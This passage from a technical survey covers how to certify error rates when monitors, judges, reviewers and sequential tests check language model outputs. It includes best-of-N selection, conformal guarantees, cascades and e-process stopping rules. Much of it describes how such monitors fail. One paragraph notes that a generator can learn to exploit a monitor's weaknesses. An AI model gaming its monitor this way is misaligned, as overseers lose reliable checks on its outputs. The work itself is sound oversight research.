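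Picking the highest-scoring draft can also increase errors as N grows. Iyengar proves that, for equally hard prompts, the share of correct answers approaches the share of correct drafts at the very top of the score range. Suppose the base error is 20% and one wrong draft in 100 scores higher than any correct draft. These wrong drafts make up one in 500 of all drafts. One of them would be the highest-scoring of 16 drafts about 3% of the time, and of 1,000 drafts about 86% of the time.

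In Iyengar's data, the better policy depended on the task. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, choosing answers by a score that combined many weak verifiers gave 86–93% accuracy, while accepting or rejecting drafts with language model judges gave about 81%. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the combined score gave only about 43%, less than the 46–49% from a single call to a judge.

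### Asking the monitor more than once

If the monitor is a language model judge, its verdict on the same draft can vary, so an operator might run it several times and take the majority. Repeating a linear probe is pointless because it always returns the same score for the same activations. If a judge's mistakes were independent across calls, three calls per draft would raise the true-accept rate in the running example from 90% to 97.2% and cut the false-accept rate from 20% to 10.4%. The released risk of a single draw would fall from 5.3% to 2.6%.

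Mistakes on the same draft tend to repeat, however. Write hₖ and fₖ for the shares of correct and wrong drafts that a majority of k calls accepts. Iyengar shows that the precision ceiling falls exactly when

fₖ / f > hₖ / h,

that is, when taking a majority increases the acceptance of wrong drafts by a larger factor than the acceptance of correct ones.

Suppose the judge accepts each of the most convincing 30% of wrong drafts with probability two-thirds and always rejects the rest. One call then accepts 20% of wrong drafts, as in the running example. A majority vote over nine calls accepts 25.7%, because most of the votes on a convincing draft are usually wrong. If the judge always accepts the same 90% of correct drafts, using nine calls instead of one raises the released risk from 5.3% to 6.7%, which exceeds a limit that one call met.

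Iyengar tested this with eight language model judges, choosing one at random for each call. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%, a relative increase of 5.2%, compared with only 2.6% for correct answers. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems but rose on others, so its average barely changed. On GPQA, going from one call to nine reduced the number of wrong answers accepted by a quarter and increased the number of correct answers accepted by 7%. With 64 drafts per question, this raised the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points.

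The GPQA result also shows why an operator can't simply put the monitor's average error rates into the retry formula. Judges accepted both correct and wrong answers at rates that varied with question difficulty. With average rates, Iyengar's formula predicted a gain of 10 points from the extra calls, twice the actual gain. It predicted 4.6 points when it used the judges' verdicts on each calibration question separately.

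Iyengar uses the formula to plan how many drafts to generate, from which models, and how many calls to spend on checking them. On new tasks, the plans came within 0.8 percentage points of the best available choice. The formula's predictions were much less accurate, and on one set of programming problems the largest prediction error among the plans averaged 3.2 to 8.5 points, depending on the budget. Most of this error was common to all the plans, so it hardly affected their ranking. An operator can therefore use the formula to choose N, but should certify the error rate by replaying the chosen policy on fresh prompts.

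### Guarantees for a set of answers

Some methods draw several answers and show the user a whole set, with a guarantee that at least one answer in it is likely to be right. Quach and colleagues' conformal language modelling takes this approach. Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, add a way to abstain when the generator can't reach the target. They first look for the smallest number of draws at which, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share α of questions have no right answer among the drafts. If even the largest number they allow is too few, the system abstains. Otherwise they use conformal risk control to set a threshold for removing doubtful answers, so that at most a share β of the sets that contained a right answer lose all of them. The overall limit on sets without a right answer is

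1 − (1 − α)(1 − β) = α + β − αβ.

With α and β both at 5%, the limit is 9.75%. On trivia questions, between 7.7% and 8.9% of the filtered sets contained no right answer, depending on which of five models wrote the answers.

Before filtering, an extra draw can only help a guarantee of this kind, because it can add a right answer to the set but never remove one. If the prompts in the running example were equally hard, two drafts would both be wrong 4% of the time. In the 80/20 mix, at least 20% of sets would lack a right answer no matter how many drafts were drawn, so SAFER would abstain at any target below 20%.

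A guarantee that a set of answers contains a right one is of little use for a system that releases only one answer. A set with one right answer and four wrong ones counts as a success, but a system that picked from it at random would be wrong 80% of the time. The guarantee suits a doctor who can compare several possible diagnoses, but not an agent that has to act on a single answer.

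## Passing rejected drafts to a stronger model or a person

Resampling helps little on prompts that the generator nearly always gets wrong. The operator can escalate those prompts to a reviewer that may answer them correctly.

### Adding up the errors

Suppose the system draws once, releases the drafts the monitor accepts and escalates the others to a reviewer who always answers. A user then gets a wrong answer either because the monitor accepted a wrong draft or because the reviewer made a mistake. No prompt takes both routes, so the two rates add up:

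total error = μf + u·ρ,

where u is the share of prompts escalated and ρ is the reviewer's error rate on those prompts. In the running example the first term is 4% and u is 24%. For 1,000 prompts:

| | Abstain after rejection | Reviewer wrong on 5% | Reviewer wrong on 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 720 | 948 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 40 | 52 | 100 |
| No answer | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Released risk | 5.3% | 5.2% | 10.0% |

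Only the first reviewer keeps the system within its 6% limit. That limit allows a ρ of at most 8.3%, or 20 mistakes in 240 reviews.

The operator has to measure ρ on escalated prompts, because these are harder than average. In the 80/20 mix from the previous section, hard prompts make up a fifth of all traffic but two-thirds of what the monitor rejects. A reviewer who is wrong on 2% of easy prompts and 17% of hard ones has an error rate of 5% across all traffic but 12% on escalated prompts. The total error is therefore 6.9%, not the 5.2% the operator would calculate using the 5% average.

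The cases that models are unsure about are harder for people too. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, had language models judge which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, then asked three to five people about each of 600 pairs. On average, 90.2% of the people agreed with the majority on pairs the models were confident enough to judge, compared with 81.5% on pairs the models passed over.

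A stronger model may also share the generator's misconceptions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate. A reviewer's agreement with a rejected draft is therefore weaker evidence that the draft is right than it would be if the two models' errors were independent. In *CopRoute*, Kasa, Kasa and Gupta (2026) account for this by adding whichever model correctly answers the most queries that the models already chosen get wrong. At a 5% target, this method needed the fewest model calls on nine of ten datasets. Like the guarantees for sets of answers, their target only requires that one of the chosen models be right.

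### An error target and a review budget

A stricter threshold usually lowers the total error if the reviewer is good, but it gives the reviewer more drafts to check. The operator needs a threshold that meets the error target without exceeding the review budget.

The operator can check the budget without labels by running the monitor on recent traffic, counting how many drafts each threshold would reject, and dropping the thresholds that reject too many. Checking the error target requires calibration prompts with labels for both the draft and the reviewer's answer. The operator can then test the remaining thresholds with Learn then Test and use the most lenient one that passes. Plain conformal risk control doesn't work here, because a stricter threshold can send a correct draft to a reviewer who gives a wrong answer.

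Sometimes no threshold satisfies both the error limit and the review budget. Suppose the example system can review only 200 drafts per 1,000 prompts, and its monitor outputs only "accept" or "reject". If the system releases the other 40 rejected drafts unreviewed, about 27 of them will be wrong, and the total error with the better reviewer rises to 7.7%. Keeping total error within the 6% limit takes at least 227 reviews. The system can instead abstain on the 40, which keeps the error rate among released answers at 5.2% but leaves those users without an answer.

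A review budget that only covers the average number of rejections will often run out. With 1,000 independent prompts a day, the monitor rejects 240 drafts on average, but more than that on almost half of all days. To limit overflow to 5% of days, the operator needs capacity for about 262 reviews a day. If the generator's error rate rises to 40%, average rejections rise to 380 a day, so the queue overflows when review is most needed.

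Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem for social media, where Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers. They show that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time in quiet periods and cause long delays in busy ones. Their rule sends a post to review only if the expected harm from relying on the AI alone outweighs the delay that one more case would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. The rule makes better use of reviewers, but it doesn't limit the error rate, and their model assumes that reviewers are always right. If the threshold changes with the queue, the outcome for one prompt also depends on the others, so a calibration that treats prompts separately no longer applies. Abstaining when reviewers have no capacity left is simpler to analyse because it can't increase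 the released-and-wrong rate.

The order in which answers are reviewed also matters. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, built a test with 720 answers, half of them wrong, and allowed 144 reviews, so at least 60% of the wrong answers had to go unreviewed. Ranking answers by how likely they were to be wrong left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, but only about 43 of those it selected could be corrected from the available evidence. A ranking that also considered how easy an error was to fix and how serious it was selected about 102 correctable ones, but left more of the severe errors unreviewed because those were often hard to fix. The errors were artificial and fixed rules decided which were correctable, so human reviewers might benefit less.

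Operators can also choose the threshold to minimise cost, as *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) does for content moderation. If a mistake costs $50, a review costs $2 and the reviewer is always right, escalation saves money on average when the model's chance of a mistake is above 4%. If the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, that chance must be above 9%. This does not by itself keep the error rate below a target.

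### Conformal Arbitrage

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, calibrate when a system switches from a Primary model, which is cheap or prioritizes helpfulness, to a more cautious Guardian, which can be a model or a person. The method needs a finite list of possible answers. The Primary scores each one, and the system keeps every answer whose score is within λ of the highest. If only one remains, the system uses it. Otherwise, the Guardian chooses among them.

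A larger λ keeps more answers and calls the Guardian more often. The loss is the Guardian's score for its best option overall minus its score for the best option that remains. Keeping more answers never increases this loss, so plain conformal risk control can be used to choose the smallest λ that meets the limit. As usual with this method, the limit then holds on average if the data are exchangeable.

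Overman and Bayati tested this on 684 four-option questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, with GPT-4.1 nano as Primary and GPT-4.1 as Guardian. They calibrated on 400 questions, tested on the other 284, and averaged over 30 random splits. The loss was one if the Guardian would have been right but the system had already dropped the correct answer.

| Policy | Accuracy | Questions sent to Guardian | Cost per 1,000 questions |
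|---|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 55.9% | 0% | $0.03 |
| α = 25% | 62.1% | 27.7% | $0.19 |
| α = 10% | 76.6% | 62.1% | $0.41 |
| α = 5% | 80.6% | 78.9% | $0.52 |
| Guardian only | 83.3% | 100% | $0.62 |

At α = 10%, accuracy was 3.1 percentage points higher than with a router that sent questions to the Guardian at random for the same cost. At α = 25%, it was 1.1 points lower.

The parameter α limits the accuracy lost by not always asking the Guardian. At α = 5% the system was still wrong on 19.4% of questions, because the Guardian alone was wrong on 16.7%. No choice of α would bring this system near a 6% error rate.

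A second experiment used 3,552 prompts, each with two replies, the more helpful of which was less safe. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness, and the Guardian always chose the reply that annotators had labelled safer. The average excess harm stayed within all six limits tested. However, this Guardian could not make a mistake by the experiment's standard, and an operator cannot assume the same of a real reviewer.

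### Trust or Escalate

Jung and colleagues bound the released risk of a whole cascade of judges. With confidence 1 − δ, the cascade disagrees with the human majority on at most a fraction α of the pairs it judges. Mistral-7B evaluates each pair first. If its confidence is too low, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and then to GPT-4 if GPT-3.5's confidence is also too low. The system abstains if GPT-4's confidence is too low as well.

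The method measures confidence by giving a judge example preferences from up to five annotators, one annotator at a time, and averaging the probabilities the judge assigns to each verdict. Disagreement between these simulated annotators lowers the confidence. On one dataset, the method halved GPT-4's calibration error compared with its ordinary token probabilities.

The judges are calibrated in order, using fixed-sequence testing and an exact binomial bound. Each judge gets a third of δ and is calibrated only on the examples that earlier judges escalated, so its error rate is measured on the harder cases it will face. The error rate among the cascade's released answers is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so if each judge's rate is at most α, the cascade's is too.

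With 500 calibration examples and δ = 10%, they repeated the experiment over 1,000 random splits:

| Task | Target agreement | Splits that met the target | Pairs judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 90.8% | 55.7% |
| Chatbot answers | 85% | 91.0% | 63.2% |

On the chatbot answers, GPT-4 made 17.5% of the judgements. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold chosen simply to meet the target on the calibration data, succeeded in only 54.4% of splits.

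The savings depend on how many annotators the system simulates. With one annotator, a cascade aiming for 80% agreement cost 21.5% as much as asking GPT-4 about every pair. With five annotators and an 85% target, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once per pair.

The guarantee assumes independent draws from one distribution. The proof also treats the first judge's threshold as fixed when the second judge is calibrated, although the same examples determine both thresholds. Calibrating each judge on fresh examples would fix this problem, which seems to have made little difference in the experiments.

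### Certifying each stage or the whole chain

Certifying every stage separately takes a lot of data because few prompts reach the later stages. In the running example with the better reviewer, certifying a released risk of at most 6% at each stage, with half of δ = 10% allotted to each, takes more than 6,000 calibration prompts, mainly because only 24% of them reach the reviewer. Testing the total error directly takes about 1,500 and allows a low error rate at one stage to offset a higher rate at another. For example, a reviewer who is wrong on 8% of escalated prompts fails the 6% stage limit, even though the system's total error is 5.9%.

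If the target is the released-and-wrong rate, each stage adds to it, so the operator has to divide the total limit among the stages. *Conformal Cascade* (Dou, Lian and Li, 2026) does this for multiple-choice questions. Each model builds a set of plausible answers that omits the right one at most a fraction α of the time, and the system accepts an answer only if it is the only one in the set. With K models the errors could add up to Kα, so a total limit of β requires α = β/K.

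In tests with two Llama models at α = 10%, the sets omitted the right answer on at most 13% of questions, well below the worst case of 20%. On two of the hardest benchmarks they never omitted it, but only because the small model's sets were too large for the system to accept any of its answers. If the last model's set is also too large, the system still gives that model's most frequent answer, without a guarantee.

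In *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) divide the overall limit α among the stages and deploy the cascade only if every stage stays within its share. This shows the operator which stage exceeds its share, but it can reject a cascade that meets the overall limit. On school mathematics problems with a 25% limit, the cascade was rejected even though the estimated total was 18.2%, because the third stage reached 3.12%, above its 3.07% share.

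All three cascades passed at the 45% limit used for the main results. But on every dataset, the middle model alone was more accurate and cheaper than the cascade. This comparison is worth making before calibrating any chain. On MMLU, the error was about 40% on the certification data and 16.7% on the test data. Chance can't explain a difference that large, so the two samples were probably not exchangeable.

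*CascadeFilter* (He, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) calibrates a whole chain at once. The system decides which documents meet a description, such as reviews that mention a billing problem. A small model reads an extract, then the full document if it is unsure, and GPT-5.5 decides the remaining cases. The system tests up to 2,048 pairs of thresholds and uses the cheapest pair that passes.

For a fixed first threshold, making the second threshold stricter can only reduce disagreement with GPT-5.5, because more documents go to GPT-5.5. The method therefore divides δ among at most 32 first thresholds and uses fixed-sequence testing for the second. Across 13 tasks, GPT-5.5 decided 14.6% of documents on average. The guarantee was at least 90% agreement with GPT-5.5, so if GPT-5.5 is wrong on 5% of documents, true accuracy could be as low as 85%.

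### Escalating or abstaining

Escalation lets users with hard prompts still get help. In the running example, the better reviewer gives 228 more users a correct answer and 12 more a wrong one. The weaker reviewer gives 180 more a correct answer and 60 more a wrong one, so abstaining is better than using this reviewer if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a correct one does good. *RADE* (2026) adds that a system that holds back an answer has other options, such as asking the user for missing information, looking up another source or blocking only an irreversible action.

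In much of the published work, the guarantee doesn't cover errors made after escalation, so critics can object that escalation merely moves the error. Sun and colleagues count answers from their fallback as having no error, and He and colleagues treat GPT-5.5 as correct by definition. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* flags uncertain cases for human review but doesn't carry out the review. If the reviewer's answers were counted as error-free, the running example would have a 4% error rate with either reviewer, although the true rates are 5.2% and 10%.

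An operator can avoid this by including the reviewer's answers in calibration, as in the test of total error above. This is straightforward if the reviewer is a model. If the reviewers are people, someone else has to check their answers, because reviewers who also supply the calibration labels will never appear to make a mistake. Without that check, the example's 4% covers only the monitor's mistakes, and the total error could in principle be as high as 28%.

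## Stopping a draft before it is finished

Some drafts run to thousands of tokens or dozens of tool calls. If the monitor scores such a draft after every step, the system can stop it partway through. This saves computation and may keep the user from seeing all of a harmful answer. But every extra check is another chance for a false alarm, which is an alarm at any step of a draft that would have turned out correct.

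### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose the monitor labels each step "doubtful" or "fine". It labels 20% of steps doubtful in drafts that end up correct and 60% in drafts that end up wrong. For simplicity, assume the labels are independent within each kind of draft. A fixed-size test waits for a set number of steps and then counts the doubtful ones. Only 3.3% of correct drafts have five or more doubtful steps among the first ten, so a test that checks once, after step ten, and raises an alarm if it finds at least five doubtful steps stays well within a 10% limit on false alarms.

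An operator who doesn't want to wait might run a test like this after every step, choosing each cut-off so that the test alone would stop at most 10% of correct drafts. Together, these tests stop 14% of correct drafts within ten steps and 20% within twenty. The total grows more slowly than it would for independent tests because each test reuses the earlier labels, but it would still approach 100% if drafts continued indefinitely.

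### Wald's test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, allows a check after every step of a draft. It divides the probability of seeing the labels so far in a wrong draft by the probability of seeing them in a correct one. The ratio starts at 1. If a step is labelled doubtful with probability 0.6 in a wrong draft and 0.2 in a correct one, each doubtful step multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.2 = 3, and each fine step multiplies it by 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

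The test stops the draft if the ratio rises to an upper limit A, and clears it if the ratio falls to a lower limit B. For a false-alarm rate α and a missed-detection rate β, Wald's approximate limits are

A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α).

With α = 10% and β = 20%, they are 8 and 0.22. An operator who only wants to limit false alarms can drop the lower limit and raise an alarm when the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 10 here. One draft might go like this:

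| Step | Label | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 |
| 1 | Doubtful | 3 |
| 2 | Fine | 1.5 |
| 3 | Doubtful | 4.5 |
| 4 | Doubtful | 13.5 (alarm) |

Over twenty steps, this rule stops about 6% of correct drafts, compared with 20% for the repeated fixed-size tests. On wrong drafts that are long enough, the ratio reaches 10 after about seven steps on average.

### Why an alarm at 1/α is safe

In a correct draft, the next factor is 3 with probability 0.2 and 0.5 with probability 0.8, so it averages 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The ratio's expected value after the next step therefore equals its current value. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines an e-value as a nonnegative number whose expected value, given everything seen so far, is at most one if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the draft will be correct. Multiplying e-values together gives an e-process.

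Ville's inequality limits how often an e-process can reach a high value when the hypothesis is true. Let W be its value, starting at 1, and stop watching when W first reaches 1/α or when the draft ends. No step increases W on average, so its expected value at the stop is at most 1. W is never negative, and it is at least 1/α whenever there is an alarm. Therefore

1 ≥ expected W at the stop ≥ (1/α) · P(alarm),

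and P(alarm) is at most α. The proof doesn't need independent steps or a known draft length.

*Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) uses Wald's test to decide when a system that samples many answers can stop and return the leading one. The test's guarantee requires factors that average at most one, and the test computes them from probabilities it assumes are known. It worked well in practice, but its guarantee doesn't hold in this setting. The paper therefore adds a second rule built from e-processes. In this rule, a reward model sets only the size of the bets, so a poor reward model makes the rule slower but doesn't invalidate its guarantee.

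### E-valuator

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply sequential testing to agents and step-by-step reasoning. They assume that the verifier's scores for successful drafts follow one distribution, with density p₁, and those for unsuccessful drafts another, with density p₀. After step t, with scores S₁ to Sₜ, the evidence that the draft will fail is

Mₜ = p₀(S₁, …, Sₜ) / p₁(S₁, …, Sₜ).

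The ratio compares whole sequences, so it allows later scores to depend on earlier ones. If an operator knew both densities, raising an alarm when the ratio reached 1/α would limit the probability of a false alarm to α without calibration data. No other e-process would grow faster in average logarithm on unsuccessful drafts.

In practice the operator has to estimate the ratio. For each step, Sadhuka and colleagues train a classifier to estimate g, the probability that the draft will succeed given its scores so far. With π for the overall share of successful drafts, Bayes' rule gives

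Mₜ = (1 − g)/g · π/(1 − π).

In the running example π is 80%, so the second factor is 4. If the classifier estimates a 40% chance of success, Mₜ is 1.5 × 4 = 6. Mₜ reaches 10 when that estimate falls to 28.6%.

The guarantee can fail when the ratio is estimated. Suppose an operator believes that 10% of steps in correct drafts are doubtful, when the true figure is 20%. The factors become 6 for a doubtful step and 0.44 for a fine one, and in correct drafts they average 1.56 instead of 1. With the alarm still at 10, the system stops 17% of correct drafts within ten steps, although the operator expects at most 10%. Sadhuka and colleagues saw this in their tests, where a rule based on Ville's inequality, with estimated ratios, exceeded its false-alarm limit on four of six datasets.

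E-valuator therefore calibrates the threshold. The operator trains the classifiers on half of the labelled drafts and, for each successful draft in the other half, records the highest value that Mₜ reached. A successful draft triggers a false alarm exactly when this maximum exceeds the threshold, so the whole draft counts as one example, and the operator can choose the threshold from the ranked maxima with a binomial calculation. If the classifiers are poor, the monitor catches fewer wrong drafts, but the limit on false alarms still holds, provided that calibration and deployment drafts are independent draws from the same distribution.

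For an overall limit of 10%, Sadhuka and colleagues aim for a false-alarm rate of at most 9% with 99% confidence. Setting the threshold alone then takes at least 49 successful drafts. In the running example, where a fifth of drafts fail and half of the data is used for the classifiers, an operator would need to label about 123 drafts. Sadhuka and colleagues found that a few hundred drafts were enough for good results, while 100 gave noisier results.

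The table shows their results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, with false alarms limited to 40%. The agent's verifier, Claude Haiku 3.5, wrote a probability of success after each tool call.

| Rule | False alarms | Wrong drafts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the stated probability falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
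| Stated probability, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The calibrated threshold on the stated probability used only 12 of the 40 percentage points it was allowed, which partly explains why it caught so few wrong drafts. A model that writes probabilities as text may favour a few round numbers, so there are few thresholds to choose from.

### A single threshold

Schirmer and colleagues use a simpler rule that raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below λ. Whether a draft triggers an alarm depends only on its lowest score, and lowering λ can only remove alarms, so an operator can calibrate λ with plain conformal risk control. A second version instead uses a confidence bound to limit the false-alarm rate with probability 1 − δ.

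They compared both versions with two forms of E-valuator, one that raises the alarm at 1/α and one that uses the calibrated threshold. The MATH tests used solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. The other tests used single harmful answers from the FineHarm dataset and conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies.

| | MATH | FineHarm | Red-team conversations |
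|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms | Within the limit, except E-valuator at 1/α on Mistral with 5% and 10% limits | Within the limit | Within the limit |
| Highest detection | E-valuator at 1/α for strict limits, at the cost of those violations | Single threshold | E-valuator with calibrated threshold |
| Earliest alarms | Single threshold | Single threshold | Single threshold |

On MATH, E-valuator with a calibrated threshold caught about as many wrong solutions as the single threshold with a confidence bound. The single thresholds raised their correct alarms about halfway through a solution, while E-valuator raised its correct alarms much later.

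The verifier mattered more than the choice of rule. When Mistral's own token probabilities replaced the trained grader, detection fell from above 90% to around 50% with all four monitors, so the more elaborate test did not make up for the weaker signal.

Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite about speed. On MATH, with a 30% limit, E-valuator stopped wrong solutions after 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative took at least 6.8. The papers' different models and verifiers may explain some of this disagreement, and so may their ways of measuring delay. Schirmer and colleagues average only over the wrong drafts that a monitor catches. Suppose one monitor catches half of all wrong ten-step drafts at step 5, and another catches those at step 5 and the rest at step 9. The second monitor is slower by this measure, averaging 7 steps instead of 5. But it is faster if the average covers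 all wrong drafts and counts missed ones as running to step 10, because it then takes 7 steps instead of 7.5.

The single threshold is the better place for an operator to start because it needs no classifiers. E-valuator is worth trying if the operator has several hundred labelled drafts to spare, since it caught more on some datasets.

### False alarms and released risk

These limits on false alarms do not limit the errors that users receive. In the running example, the monitor stops 10% of correct drafts and 80% of wrong ones, and released risk is 5.3%. If detection falls to 50% while false alarms stay at 10%, the false-alarm guarantee still holds, but the system releases 720 correct drafts and 100 wrong ones, and released risk rises to 12.2%.

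The detection rate an operator needs depends on how often the generator is wrong. In the running example, the monitor has to catch 77% of wrong drafts to keep released risk within 6% at a 10% false alarm rate. Under the same conditions, it has to catch 48% if the generator is wrong 10% of the time, like Haiku on MATH, and 98% if the generator is wrong 74% of the time, like Mistral.

An operator can limit missed detections instead. Schirmer and colleagues do this by calibrating on wrong drafts and choosing the lowest λ that catches enough of them. The limit held on MATH, but strict limits caused many false alarms. Schirmer and colleagues write that E-valuator can't offer such a guarantee, while Sadhuka and colleagues say that swapping the two hypotheses is enough. The swap does limit missed detections, but evidence then builds up in favour of a draft instead of against it. The system can therefore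 clear good drafts early, while a bad draft is one that still hasn't been cleared by the end.

To guarantee released risk itself, an operator can let every calibration draft run to the end, replay each candidate alarm rule on the drafts, and count those that finish without an alarm as released. Learn then Test applies here the same way it does to finished drafts.

### Alarms that come too late

If a chat service shows text as the model writes it, stopping the draft doesn't take back what the user has already read. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) measures whether an alarm comes before a failure begins. The failures were endless repetition loops in responses from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A language model marked the token where each loop began, and people checked the marks in the test data. The monitors were linear probes, with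 thresholds set to raise alarms on at most 5% of healthy responses.

AUROC showed almost nothing about how early the probes flagged a loop. For Apertus, one of the models, it stayed above 0.96 whichever layer the probe read, but the probe flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the loop at the best layer as at the worst. Even a rule that only checked whether a response had reached the length limit, and so could never give advance warning, had a nearly perfect AUROC, because every loop ran to that limit.

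On Apertus and Llama, the probes usually raised their first alarm before the loop began, by a median of 137 to 232 tokens, but on Mistral they usually raised it afterwards. De Negri and colleagues trained the probes to respond from 256 tokens before the loop, so a probe trained only to recognise failures might give advance warning less often. The start of a wrong argument may also be harder to identify than the start of a loop, which is unusually clear.

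### Starting again after an alarm

After an alarm, the system can discard the partial draft and start a new one. This reduces the harm from false alarms but gives wrong drafts more chances to pass the monitor. Suppose that on each attempt the monitor flags 10% of correct drafts and 80% of wrong ones, and that some prompts always produce correct drafts while the others always produce wrong ones.

| Maximum attempts | Correct-draft prompts left without an answer | Wrong-draft prompts that get a wrong answer |
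|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 1% | 36% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 49% |

The false-alarm rate per draft is still 10%, so a guarantee on that rate does not reveal the change. Released risk can also rise, as it does with redraws of finished drafts.

An operator can limit missed detections over all attempts by giving each attempt a share of the total allowed miss rate. With three attempts and a total of 20%, each attempt may let through 6.7% of wrong drafts, which requires a stricter monitor and so causes more false alarms. If the number of attempts has no fixed maximum, the shares can shrink fast enough to add up to no more than the total. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) does this for a test that resets its evidence when the text drifts. Segment j gets 6δ/(π²j²) of the total δ. With δ = 10%, the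 evidence must reach 16.4 in the first segment and 411 in the fifth, so frequent resets soon make it very hard to reach a decision.

A generator that sees why the monitor rejected its last attempt can learn to exploit the monitor's weaknesses. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, give a guarantee that covers this case. Their hypothesis is that a proposal is wrong, and the system accepts the proposal only if there is enough evidence against it. They start from an estimated likelihood ratio L, which may be inaccurate, and compare it with the ratios of m logged proposals from the same round of earlier runs, all known to be wrong:

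E = (m + 1) · L(new) / (L(new) + sum of the m logged ratios).

If the new proposal is also wrong, it is equally likely to be any of the m + 1, so its ratio's expected share of the total is 1/(m + 1) and the expected value of E is 1. This is true however poor the estimate is, as long as the operator calculates all m + 1 ratios in the same way. For example, if 99 logged ratios average 1 and the new ratio is 11, E is 100 × 11/110 = 10.

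Suppose the system may make four attempts and stops at the first proposal it accepts. To limit the chance of accepting a wrong one to 6% over the whole run, it can allot 1.5% to each attempt and require E ≥ 1/0.015, or 66.7. Since E can't exceed m + 1, each round needs at least 66 logged wrong proposals. The guarantee requires runs to be independent and drawn from the same distribution, but the generator may adapt in any way within a run. The guarantee limits the released-and-wrong rate, because a run that accepts nothing counts as error-free.

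### Giving up on a line of reasoning

Models that reason at length before answering often generate thousands of tokens on problems they will get wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen et al., 2026) trains a small network on the generator's activations to estimate, at every token, the chance that the final answer will be correct. The system abstains when this chance falls below the value of abstaining, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. If passing the problem to a person is worth 0.3, the system abstains when the chance falls below 30%. E-valuator's alarm at 28.6% in the running example is the same kind of rule, but its threshold is chosen for different reasons.

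Davidov and colleagues prove that this rule does at least as well on average as always finishing, if the estimated chances are exact. The rule still beat the alternatives in their tests, where the estimates were inexact. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems, Phi-3-mini solved 16% of problems. When the system abstained on 90% of them, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% when it used only the prompt to decide whether to abstain. They calibrate the threshold to reach a chosen abstention rate, not to limit the error rate.

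### Stopping once the answer has settled

A model may also keep reasoning long after it has found its answer. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) describes a system that asks the model for a provisional answer after each paragraph and counts how many times in a row that answer has stayed the same. The system stops and answers when one e-process accumulates enough evidence that this stability is rising above its recent average, and gives up when another accumulates enough evidence that it is falling.

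Neither process needs calibration data, but the guarantee limits only how often the system stops when the signal has no real trend. A model that settles firmly on a wrong answer also produces a rising signal, so α does not bound the rate of wrong answers, as the paper acknowledges. Across three models and four mathematics datasets, using at most half of the tokens, the method reached 57.4% accuracy, compared with 44.1% for the best version of a competing method that calibrates its thresholds on 50 problems. Without the option to give up, the gap was smaller, 56.7% against 54.5%.

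Shihab and colleagues similarly guarantee that their system rarely stops before it has gathered enough information. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it stopped too early 8.3% of the time, within the 10% limit, but only 76.8% of its answers were correct. Their e-process also relies on estimated averages. Without safety factors in those estimates, the system stopped too early 12.4% of the time.

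*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) certifies a limit on lost questions. A question is lost if the model would have answered it correctly after full reasoning but answers it wrongly when cut short. For one problem about two people's ages, Qwen3-32B wrote 1,060 tokens of reasoning. Stopping it after 512 would still have given the right answer, 109, but stopping it after 256 would have given 112 and lost the question.

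They use Learn then Test to keep the share of lost questions within 5%, with 95% confidence, which requires at least 59 calibration questions. Their baseline is a static budget that stops every draft after the same number of tokens, and they certify that number in the same way. They compare this baseline with LearnStop, a classifier that uses the confidence and stability of provisional answers, and HiddenStop, a linear probe on the model's activations. The table shows how many tokens each method saved with Qwen3-8B.

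| Questions | Static budget | LearnStop | HiddenStop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 13.7% | 25.2% | 14.1% |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 31.1% | 26.0% | 18.9% |

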